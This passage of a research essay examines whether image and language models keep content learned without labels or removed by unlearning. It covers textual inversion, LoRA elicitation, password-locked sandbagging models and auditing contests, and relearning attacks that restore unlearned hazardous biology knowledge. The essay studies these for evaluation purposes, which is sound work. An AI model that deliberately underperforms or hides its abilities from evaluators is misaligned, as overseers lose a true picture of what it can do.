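Before erasure, the model had learned to turn a particular vector into Van Gogh's style. UCE and ESD-x changed only the cross-attention weights, which control how the prompt affects the image, and they had the highest recovery rates in the comparison by Lu and colleagues. Textual inversion probably found another vector that triggers what the model had learned from training with the name. Training on Karsten's paintings without her name doesn't reward a model for learning to turn a particular vector into her style, so recovery rates for erased concepts may overestimate the chance of recovering it. They may also underestimate that chance, because nobody has trained the label-stripped model to avoid her style.

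Inversion could fail even if the model has learned the content. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a developer deletes every caption in the dataset. The finished model might still produce a Karsten once in 10,000 pictures, but it would not have learned to use prompts. Changing v would not systematically bring its predictions closer to her work, so the search would have no way to improve v.

Real models are far from this extreme, because they learn from millions of other captions. Textual inversion can use what the network learned from them about skies, outlines and other painters, and combine it in proportions that no phrase expresses, so it should get closer to Karsten than a description can. But if another painter also makes green skies and has similar captions, training never required the network to distinguish the two by their vectors, and the search might only find a vector for both of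 them. Changing the activations directly could then work better, because it doesn't depend on how the network processes prompts.

The experiments above used content that either had a name in training or was rare or missing, so they don't cover Karsten's case. Adding a third model to the digit experiment would cover it. A researcher could train this model with the zeros labelled "digit" instead of "zero", then run the same search on all three models and compare their error on zeros not used in the search. If the model with unlabelled zeros did nearly as well as the one with labelled zeros, and much better than the one without zeros, inversion would have retrieved something the model learned without a name. However, zeros make up about a tenth of the digits, so the test would have to use far fewer of them to resemble the case of a painter with 600 works among six million.

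## Light fine-tuning: retrieving an ability or teaching it

Someone with a copy of a model can also change its weights. To get Odile Karsten's style, they could collect a few dozen of her paintings, put the same made-up word in every caption, and train a LoRA on them for about an hour. If the model could then reproduce her style, we still wouldn't know whether it had learned it from the 600 unnamed paintings or only during that hour.

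This problem is worse for fine-tuning than for textual inversion because fine-tuning usually adjusts many more numbers. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses a method similar to textual inversion to teach language models invented words, such as one that asks for explanations a child could follow. Learning one word's vector meant adjusting 4,096 numbers, while a LoRA trained for comparison had 3,407,872, giving it about 800 times as much room to store something new.

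### Why one example can be enough

Suppose a rule assigns each of the ten digits an answer from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed. If a model has already learned 16 such rules, fine-tuning only has to identify the one the user wants, which takes log2(16), or 4 bits. One digit with its answer can supply up to log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, so two or three examples are usually enough. A model that has learned none of the rules needs an example for every digit. If the digits are drawn at random, this takes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10), or about 29 examples on average.

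Donoway and colleagues, who analyse both situations more generally, argue that when a model already has an ability, a single example may be enough to show which of its abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows which kind of answer the user wants. By the earlier estimate, picking out Karsten's style takes about 13.3 bits, which one painting could easily supply to a model that recognised the style. Real training uses examples less efficiently than this, so it would probably need more than one.

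To tell the two situations apart, Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ_i [ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*) ]

Here ℓ is the model's error on training example i just before it trains on that example. It equals −log2 of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it is measured in bits. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum is roughly the amount of useful information the model gained from its training examples.

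Two hypothetical models both start with an error of 4 bits per example and finish at 0.5. The first drops to 0.5 after one example, so its EDL is 3.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 1.75 bits above its final error, so its EDL is about 1,750 bits. Both models have the same starting and final scores, but the second had to learn 500 times as much. If the answers in the training data are random, EDL stays around zero however long training lasts, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

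*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce a large fraction of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments showed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

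Training very few weights can also be enough to elicit an ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only a small random selection of a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, which leaves little room for a new skill. This suggests a stricter test than training an ordinary LoRA. If training 100 weights is enough to make a model paint like Karsten, most of the style was probably already in the model.

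These measures can still mislead. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model often learns the format of an answer before it learns to get the answer right, and the quick early gain looks like elicitation. They recommend scoring only the answer itself. A similar problem could arise with Karsten if a model quickly learned to produce green skies and heavy outlines, which were enough to pass a classifier, but never learned anything subtler about her work.

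An ability can also be partly present. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models to match medical terms with their identifier codes. How quickly a model learned each pairing depended strongly on what it had already partly encoded, and one model could have partly encoded a term that another had not encoded at all. A label-stripped model might likewise have encoded some of what defines a Karsten and learn the rest from the examples.

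Learning from a small number of examples also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple kind of network, that fine-tuning can add a feature that was absent from the original training without disturbing the old ones. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the dimension d of the problem. Fine-tuning can therefore teach something new from few examples when the model has already learned most of what it needs.

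### Painters' styles on a model that had never seen paintings

Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model shows this with real painters. They removed art from a collection of camera images, first by searching captions for art-related words and then by using CLIP to find pictures that resembled art. They trained the image network from scratch on the remaining 9.11 million photographs. For the text encoder, they used BERT instead of CLIP because CLIP had been trained on pictures of art. BERT was trained only on text, so it may contain facts about Picasso but nothing about what his paintings look like.

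They then trained a separate LoRA for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist and about 22 on average. Each caption C described what the painting showed. A second version, C*, added "in the style of V* art", where V* was a made-up word. The training minimised

L = ‖ε_new(x_t, C*, t) − ε‖² + 50 ‖ε_new(x_t, C, t) − ε_old(x_t, C, t)‖²

where ε_old is the photograph model's noise prediction and ε_new is the prediction with the LoRA added. The first term is ordinary training with the made-up word in the caption. The second penalises any change in what the model does without that word. Together they create a new label for the style and keep the style out of everything else.

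The researchers scored how closely the new pictures matched each artist's paintings, using a network designed to compare styles.

| Model | How the user asked for the style | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph model | LoRA trained on the artist's paintings | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Artist's name in the prompt | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | StyleAligned, with no training | 0.47 |
| Photograph model | StyleAligned, with no training | 0.22 |

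In a separate study with human judges, 76.2% preferred the LoRA's style to what Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name. That is a fairly easy test, though, because artists' names often worked poorly in Stable Diffusion. The LoRA's pictures also matched the rest of the prompt slightly less well, scoring 0.21 against 0.26. The photograph model had no knowledge of Matisse's or Derain's style to retrieve, so a successful LoRA doesn't show that a model already knew a style.

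In a more informative comparison, both models had a LoRA and redid an existing picture in an artist's style. People preferred the photograph model's version 52.6% of the time, and adding the artist's name to Stable Diffusion's prompt didn't change that figure. Stable Diffusion had trained on 600 million images, about a third of which contained artwork by the researchers' estimate, yet it had no visible advantage. On this evidence, the ratio T_absent / T_unlabelled for a painter's style could be close to 1. However, Stable Diffusion was trained on data that included the artists' names, so it is not a label-stripped model. The study also doesn't report how the two models compare with only one or two paintings, where an advantage from earlier training would be easiest to see. And because both models started from an existing picture, neither had to produce the composition itself.

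StyleAligned separates the models much better. Without any training, it makes a new picture share some of the network's internal features with a reference picture in the desired style, so the result depends on what the network can already represent. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 on the model that had seen only photographs. People chose the photograph model with its LoRA over Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned only 31.5% of the time.

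Some of that gap may come from the scale of Stable Diffusion's training rather than from art. The model trained on about 66 times as many images with 13 times as much computation, and it also made better pictures of everyday scenes. A fair control would match Stable Diffusion's size, training length and number of images but exclude paintings from its training data.

The filtered collection also still contained some art. The researchers found artwork in 315 of 10,000 images inspected before filtering and in 71 of 10,000 inspected afterwards. The 71 included 38 sculptures, 12 logos and 3 drawings, but no paintings. At that rate, the full filtered collection would contain about 65,000 images with some art, including about 2,700 drawings. Finding no paintings in the sample is also consistent with as many as 2,700 in the full filtered collection. The model may have learned a little about art from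 these images, but they are unlikely to include enough work by any one painter to teach a style.

The model may have learned much of what it needed from the photographs. When the researchers estimated which training images had most influenced an example in Matisse's style and one in Lichtenstein's, the top results were photographs. For a Picasso example, all of the top five were paintings from the LoRA's training set. Many styles may be new combinations of colours, edges and shapes that a model can learn from any images, while some, like cubism, may depend more on the examples.

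Twenty-two paintings is also far below the 112 to 241 pictures that Verma and colleagues estimated Stable Diffusion needs in its training data to imitate an artist. The figures differ because a LoRA trains only on the chosen paintings, while 200 pictures among 600 million are one in three million, and the network has to learn the artist's name alongside everything else. An artist below the threshold is hard to imitate by typing their name, but someone with 22 of their paintings and a copy of the model can still fine-tune it to imitate them.

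### Abilities locked behind a password

Teaching a model a painter's style takes so little training that it is hard to tell from retrieving the style. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a language model that has a difficult ability and training it to hide that ability, so they know it is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this with a secret password in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained the model to give a strong answer when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion.

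The password is an opaque conditioning label, like "by zq81f" in a painting's caption. It works, but the person testing the model doesn't have it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability. For example, a prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. By this definition, a model that had learned Karsten's style but didn't produce it in response to any description would not possess the capability, even if a little fine-tuning brought it out.

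The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password, by fine-tuning them on correct answers.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Often one, but accuracy stayed well below the level with the password |
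| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | A few hundred |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The researchers think multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because each answer is less informative and easier to memorise. A choice among four options gives at most 2 bits of information, while a single complete program can be enough to show that the user wants working code.

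They also fine-tuned locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though usually less accurate than they were with the password. This is evidence of retrieval, because the examples didn't contain the full ability that the models then showed. A similar test for Karsten would be to fine-tune a label-stripped model on mediocre imitations of her work and see whether its pictures come closer to her real paintings than the imitations do.

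Unlocking also spread between subjects. Training a model on one kind of mathematics problem restored its ability on the others, and training on programming could restore its mathematical ability. This often worked even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that the lock had never covered restored much less.

Sometimes a tester can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it generates a correct answer. This recovered most of the programming ability if the model's default answers were already good enough. It worked less well on mathematics when the default answers came from a very weak model, because there were few correct ones to reward. An image model trained without identifying labels could have the same problem, since it might produce only one Karsten in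 10,000 tries.

Most of these locks came from briefly fine-tuning a finished model, which may have changed it only superficially. To check this, the researchers trained small networks on a toy task, some locked from the start and others locked later. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same level, though the total was still small. The networks locked from the start are closer to Karsten's case, since her name was missing throughout training.

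A larger test shows how hard it is to infer a hidden ability from a model's improvement after training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. One team made five models, some of which used password locks to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and another team had to identify those models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore the full performance of every locked model. But the same training sometimes improved models that had no lock, and the second team classified only two of the five models correctly even when it was allowed to train them.

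The unlocked models weren't supposed to be underperforming, since the rules required them to score within five percentage points of the model they came from. They may have improved by learning the expected format, or through other abilities that ordinary prompts didn't fully bring out. A jump in score after one example can therefore show that a model had more ability than it displayed, but not that someone hid that ability.

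### When fine-tuning recovers less

Later studies also found that fine-tuning can remove a password lock, but not always. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, depending on the model. A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better after fine-tuning than it had with the password.

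They got similar results without changing any weights. They compared a model's activations with and without the password and found a direction that distinguished the two. They then set the activations' value along that direction to what it would be with the password, which recovered 94% to 101%. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction, and a direction found with school science questions also worked on other subjects. But the method needs examples of the model behaving as if unlocked. When the researchers tried to do without the password, the method recovered only about 28% in one test.

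*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, had reached a different conclusion about changing activations. According to Le and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden abilities in that benchmark but adding a direction to the activations could not, and only fine-tuning worked for programming. The benchmark also introduced a hardened lock. After adding a password, the researchers trained the model further so that its internal activations, as well as its answers, would differ when the password was missing.

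Le and colleagues built their own version of this lock, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. With the password, the model's accuracy was still within four percentage points of the original, so almost all of the ability was there. Someone who had tried only fine-tuning might have concluded that the ability was gone.

Even ordinary locks can resist fine-tuning on few examples. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested two versions of Mistral from the 2025 benchmark. The table shows the accuracy they reached without the password.

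| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Hardened lock, base model | Hardened lock, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the ordinary password locks, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. This is also good evidence that the ability was retrieved rather than taught, because five answered questions can't contain the answers to all the others, and the weights didn't change. On the hardened base model, fine-tuning worked better than the five examples.

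Fine-tuning probably did poorly in large part because there were so few demonstrations. The study's main comparison used only four, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between runs. Across five runs of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A third method, which adjusted only selected parts of the network, reached about 52% on both password-locked models with far less variation. Whether the same four examples are enough to reveal an ability can therefore depend on which weights the tester trains.

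The hardened locks show the opposite problem. Fine-tuning worked well on one of the Mistral models but poorly on the version that Le and colleagues built. The underlying models and training recipes differed, and either could explain the gap. A failed attempt to restore an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless several methods fail and a control model shows what failure should look like.

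### How a lock differs from a label that never existed

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) traced how a password lock switches an ability off in three models. Early layers detect whether the prompt calls for a poor answer and encode this along one direction in the activations. A later layer uses that value to determine the answer. Changing the value at a single layer in between restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. This failed on the hardened lock, which spreads the change over many layers.

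A model trained on Karsten's unnamed paintings has no such switch, because nobody trained it to produce her style in one situation and avoid it in another. Unlocking probably spreads between subjects only when the same switch holds them back. If one switch holds back both programming and mathematics, a demonstration in either can unlock both. Fine-tuning on fifty of Karsten's paintings would give the model a label for her style, but there is no reason to expect it to bring out another unnamed painter's style as well.

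Locked abilities are also unusually prominent. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do a task well whenever the password was present, and they acknowledge that abilities hidden in other ways may be less "salient" and so harder to bring out. Training with a password also forces the model to keep strong and weak answers apart. Karsten's style is rare, and the model may have partly merged it with other styles, so an estimate of one demonstration is too optimistic for retrieving it.

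In another respect, a missing label should be easier to overcome than a lock, because there is nothing to undo. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that first learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that left out half of its rules. When trained on the full grammar again, the networks took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than a new network took to learn them, because they first had to unlearn the habit of avoiding those rules. For a network like this, the training-time ratio T_absent / T_unlabelled would be below 1, even though the network had once known the rules. A label-stripped model has no habit of avoiding Karsten, so a low ratio would be more meaningful there.

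### Three models from the same data

None of these experiments trains the same network on three versions of one dataset, with the content labelled in one, unlabelled in another and absent from the third. Ren and colleagues compare a model that saw labelled art with one that saw almost none, but the two models were trained on different data. In a password lock, the label is always present in training. *Bits That Count* makes the right kind of comparison by controlling for prior knowledge, but it doesn't separate knowledge learned with a label from knowledge learned without one.

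The toy task from Greenblatt and colleagues would be an easy place to start. It uses 32 simple functions that turn one short string of digits into another, and each prompt names the functions to apply. A researcher could train one network with all the names, a second with eight of the names replaced by the same blank, and a third without those eight functions. The second network's training examples for the eight functions would contain only the blank, the digits and the results, so it would have to learn a mixture of the eight, and a prompt would have no way to specify one of them.

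The researcher would then choose one of the eight functions, give it a new name, and fine-tune all three networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples. Identifying one of eight functions takes only 3 bits of information, so if the second network had learned the functions separately, it should need only a few examples to connect the new name to the right one. The third would have to learn the function as well as its name. If the second network needed about as many examples as the third, removing the name would have prevented the second network from learning the function in a usable form.

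The chosen function would have to be hard to build from the other 24. Otherwise, all three networks might learn it equally fast, as may have happened with the painters' styles. The researcher could also gradually reduce the unnamed functions from a quarter of the data to 1 example in 10,000, to find out when the second network loses its head start.

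## What unlearning-recovery studies show

When a language model that has undergone unlearning stops answering questions about a subject, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Researchers have tested for this in several ways and usually found that much of the knowledge remains.

### Replacing the names in Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) introduced the unlearning method closest to label removal. They tried to make Meta's open model Llama-2 7B behave as if it had never read the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one hour, whereas training the model had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, which made retraining it without the books impractical.

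The researchers had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books and suggest a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They put about 1,500 such replacements into the text and recorded which words Llama-2 predicted next. The model predicts "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but a more ordinary word when the name is unfamiliar.

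This didn't remove every trace of the books, so they also trained a copy of the model further on the original text. The copy became even more inclined to continue any sentence with details from the books, and the researchers marked down the words it favoured:

v_generic = v_translated − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_translated)

Each v is a list of scores for every possible next word. Llama-2 produces v_translated from the text with generic names, and the further-trained copy produces v_reinforced from the original text. The researchers set α to 5 and took the word with the highest score in v_generic as the new target. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 to predict these targets from the original text, with the real names still in it. The name "Harry Potter" therefore appeared many times in training, and the model learned to continue the text as if he were an unfamiliar character.

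Label removal takes the name out of the training data. Eldan and Russinovich considered giving the word "Harry" the embedding of a name like "Jon", which is closer to label replacement. They rejected this because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back. They wanted the model to forget the link between Harry Potter and magic, and a new name would leave that link in place.

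"Who's Harry Potter?" measured a model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books before and after unlearning by having it complete 300 prompts and scoring the details it revealed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on seven tests of general ability fell by less than three percentage points. The model still leaked a few details, such as naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. The researchers acknowledged that their prompts might miss hidden knowledge, and released the model so that others could look for it.

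### Other prompts, other languages and relearning

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that the familiarity score favoured the unlearning method, because the score counts words specific to Harry Potter, which the model had learned to avoid. They wrote 1,239 trivia questions instead. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers, and nearly as well when choosing between two answers.

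The study also used small classifiers, called probes, to pick the right answer from the models' activations. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original. However, the wrong answers to these questions were fairly implausible, so some of the probes' success could come from detecting which answers were plausible. The study had no control model trained without the books to test this.

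The results in other languages were mixed. When Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still showed less familiarity than the original, but this is a weak test because Llama-2 does poorly in both languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian, such as who Dumbledore is, easily drew out correct answers. The results may differ because answering a direct question is easier than continuing a story in a language the model handles badly.

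Finally, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, taken from the first three books. Its familiarity came close to the original model's level before fine-tuning, but remained below the original's level after the same fine-tuning. This is ambiguous evidence of hidden knowledge, because the sentences directly answered some of the test questions.

### Training on some facts and testing others

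Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes recovering unlearned facts from learning them again. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so this training can't teach the model the test answers. It can only reduce a general suppression of such facts. If the model then answers the test questions correctly, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

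Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights and U is the unlearning method. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

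The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods. One trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts while maintaining its performance elsewhere. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's activations when a prompt involves the unwanted subject. The third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned during the original training, fine-tuning the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

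Most of the knowledge had survived, but that figure slightly overstates how much came back, because guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70% and the recovered one 62%, the recovery rate would be about 88%, but only 82% of the accuracy above guessing would have returned.

Deeb and Roger checked the design with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned the birth years was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the training taught it little or nothing about the test answers. This control was possible only because the facts were invented. For real events, the argument depends on the facts being independent of one another.

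The birth years also produced an exception when the researchers taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. RMU failed again, but the recovery rate with the other two methods was below 35%. Accuracy after recovery must therefore also have been below 35%, close to that of the model that never learned the birth years. The researchers suspect that the facts were easier to remove because fine-tuning had stored them superficially. If so, results on recently taught facts are a poor guide to content that was in the training set from the start, as Odile Karsten's paintings were.

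The test can also miss hidden knowledge if a model hides each fact separately, because training on some facts might not bring back others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this problem by making a model hide certain people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%.

### Recovery from a few harmless examples

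Recovery often takes much less data. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly. The researchers fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the material it was supposed to retain, which did not overlap with the hazardous material.

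| Method | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary training to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

After training on ten examples from other subjects, the RMU version gained the equivalent of about 400 correct answers, which those examples could hardly have taught it. NPO, which trains the model to make its old answers less likely, resisted recovery better but damaged general knowledge more. After training on 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully. Removing certain directions from the RMU version's activations also restored its original accuracy, without any change to its weights.

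A model can also recover a name it has unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. This kind of recovery worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning.

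In other experiments, general facts about the main characters helped a model reproduce memorised passages from a Harry Potter book. General public information that didn't contain the answers to the test questions also restored much of an unlearned model's hazardous knowledge. The average rating of one model's answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, close to its level before unlearning.

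Hu and colleagues used lists of common first names to investigate why this works. They trained a model to memorise lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and then made it unlearn them. They fine-tuned it again on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", and checked whether it would produce "Mark" next.

| Fine-tuning steps | Recovery if the pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
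|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The more often the two names had appeared together, the more easily one brought back the other. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the association between them.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text restores unlearned facts mainly when it shares their sentence structure, and that breaking up this structure suppresses the recovery. Sentence structure may therefore matter more than related subject matter in triggering recovery. But it doesn't supply the missing fact, so the model must still have stored it.

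### A thin wrapper over an intact ability

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for these results: fine-tuning usually leaves an ability intact and adds a small transformation on top, called a wrapper.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. The networks seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. If fine-tuning had changed the weights only slightly, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, because those neurons were a wrapper around it. Larger changes to the weights could alter the underlying ability as well.

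The researchers also trained language models to write short children's stories with features such as plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. They trained a control model on the same kind of stories without any twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists. The table shows the share of stories in which a classifier found a twist, for the control model and the two fine-tuned models that started from the same level.

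| Further training steps | First fine-tuned model | Second fine-tuned model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Before the further training, testing the models' stories could not have shown which models had once learned to write twists. The difference appeared within 30 steps of that training. Testing only at the end would have missed it, because the control model, which had not learned twists before, eventually wrote as many as the others. The percentages are noisy (one of the other fine-tuned models went from 88% at step 30 to 50% at step 300), but prediction error also fell faster in all the fine-tuned models than in the control.

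The evidence for wrappers comes from small models, and the mechanism in larger ones is less certain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the reason for quick relearning in large language models as poorly understood.

### When recovery tests mislead

Some apparent recovery may be new learning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other fictional authors. Phi-1.5 was released before anyone had invented these authors, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. The questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess.

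This objection is strong against tests that use similar sets of invented people without a control model. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger's test with random birth years, because they measured this effect and found it small. Łucki and colleagues did not have a comparison model that had never learned hazardous biology, so better guessing could explain part of the improvement they found, though ten examples give a model little opportunity to learn to guess better.

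Feng and colleagues also object to a test in which Łucki and colleagues searched for a 100-token string that would restore an unlearned model's accuracy when placed before each question. They estimate that such a string can hold 100 × log2(32,000), or about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers the model gave with it amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. But Łucki and colleagues used only six questions in the search, and the answers to six four-way questions contain just 12 bits. The string's capacity alone therefore doesn't show that it supplied the rest of the answers.

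The test format has a clearer effect. With the string in place, the model was right 53.9% of the time when Feng and colleagues looked at which answer letter it favoured, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning also restored the accuracy of models unlearned with NPO when they chose a letter, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. A "recovered" model may therefore recognise the right option without being able to produce it. For Karsten, the equivalent would be a model that can tell her paintings from others but can't make new ones.

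Quick recovery doesn't prove that a model kept any information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model recovers in one training step even though its developers excluded the data entirely. A control model would recover equally fast in such a case.

### Methods that resist recovery for longer

Newer methods try to make unlearning harder to undo. Some simulate later fine-tuning during unlearning, according to *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026). *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes others that train the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, or that look for weights at which small changes have little effect.

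*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) provides some of the most relevant evidence because it includes a model that never trained on the unwanted data. The researchers changed the unlearning updates to treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the removed data. The change reduced recovery for every unlearning objective tested. With one of them, NPO, the model stayed close to the one that never trained on the data throughout the fine-tuning. This weakens the view that unlearning can only hide information, though the study tested only one kind of attack at this scale.

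*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes another approach, which is to train a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. Because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs, an ability that never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to transfer. Karsten's style would be harder to eliminate this way if the unlearned network still produced it once in 10,000 pictures, since the new network would learn to imitate those pictures too.

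Suppressing knowledge can make a model more resistant to learning it than a model that never saw the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly suppressed medical knowledge during the original training, and the resulting model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to acquire that knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone. Slow relearning can therefore reflect active resistance as well as missing knowledge.

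Most unlearning methods remain easy to reverse. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, found that fine-tuning on twenty of the removed examples substantially restored other removed examples for every method they evaluated. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, unlearning had stopped while the model still favoured the removed answers slightly more than a model that had never learned them. Their proposed fix continues unlearning until the two models favour those answers equally.

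Developers' own tests may also be too optimistic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best results confirmed by other teams are around several hundred training steps. A step can use several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but someone who has the weights can still run several hundred steps easily.

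### Content that the model learned with its name

These studies are good evidence that a language model can stop responding to a name while retaining knowledge of the subject, as Pham and colleagues found for image models. But the models had learned the content with its names before unlearning, so the 88% recovery rate measures how much of that knowledge survived, not how much a model would have learned from the same content without the names.

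Names may be important to that learning. A novel mentions its hero on nearly every page, and his name helps a model connect what he does in one chapter with what happens to him in another. If a developer changed every "Harry" to "Jon" before training, the model could still make these connections, and a reader who knew about the swap could translate its answers. If the developer replaced every character's name with "person", the model might learn the general style of the books but often fail to work out who did what. Fine-tuning couldn't then recover those facts, because the model would never have learned them.

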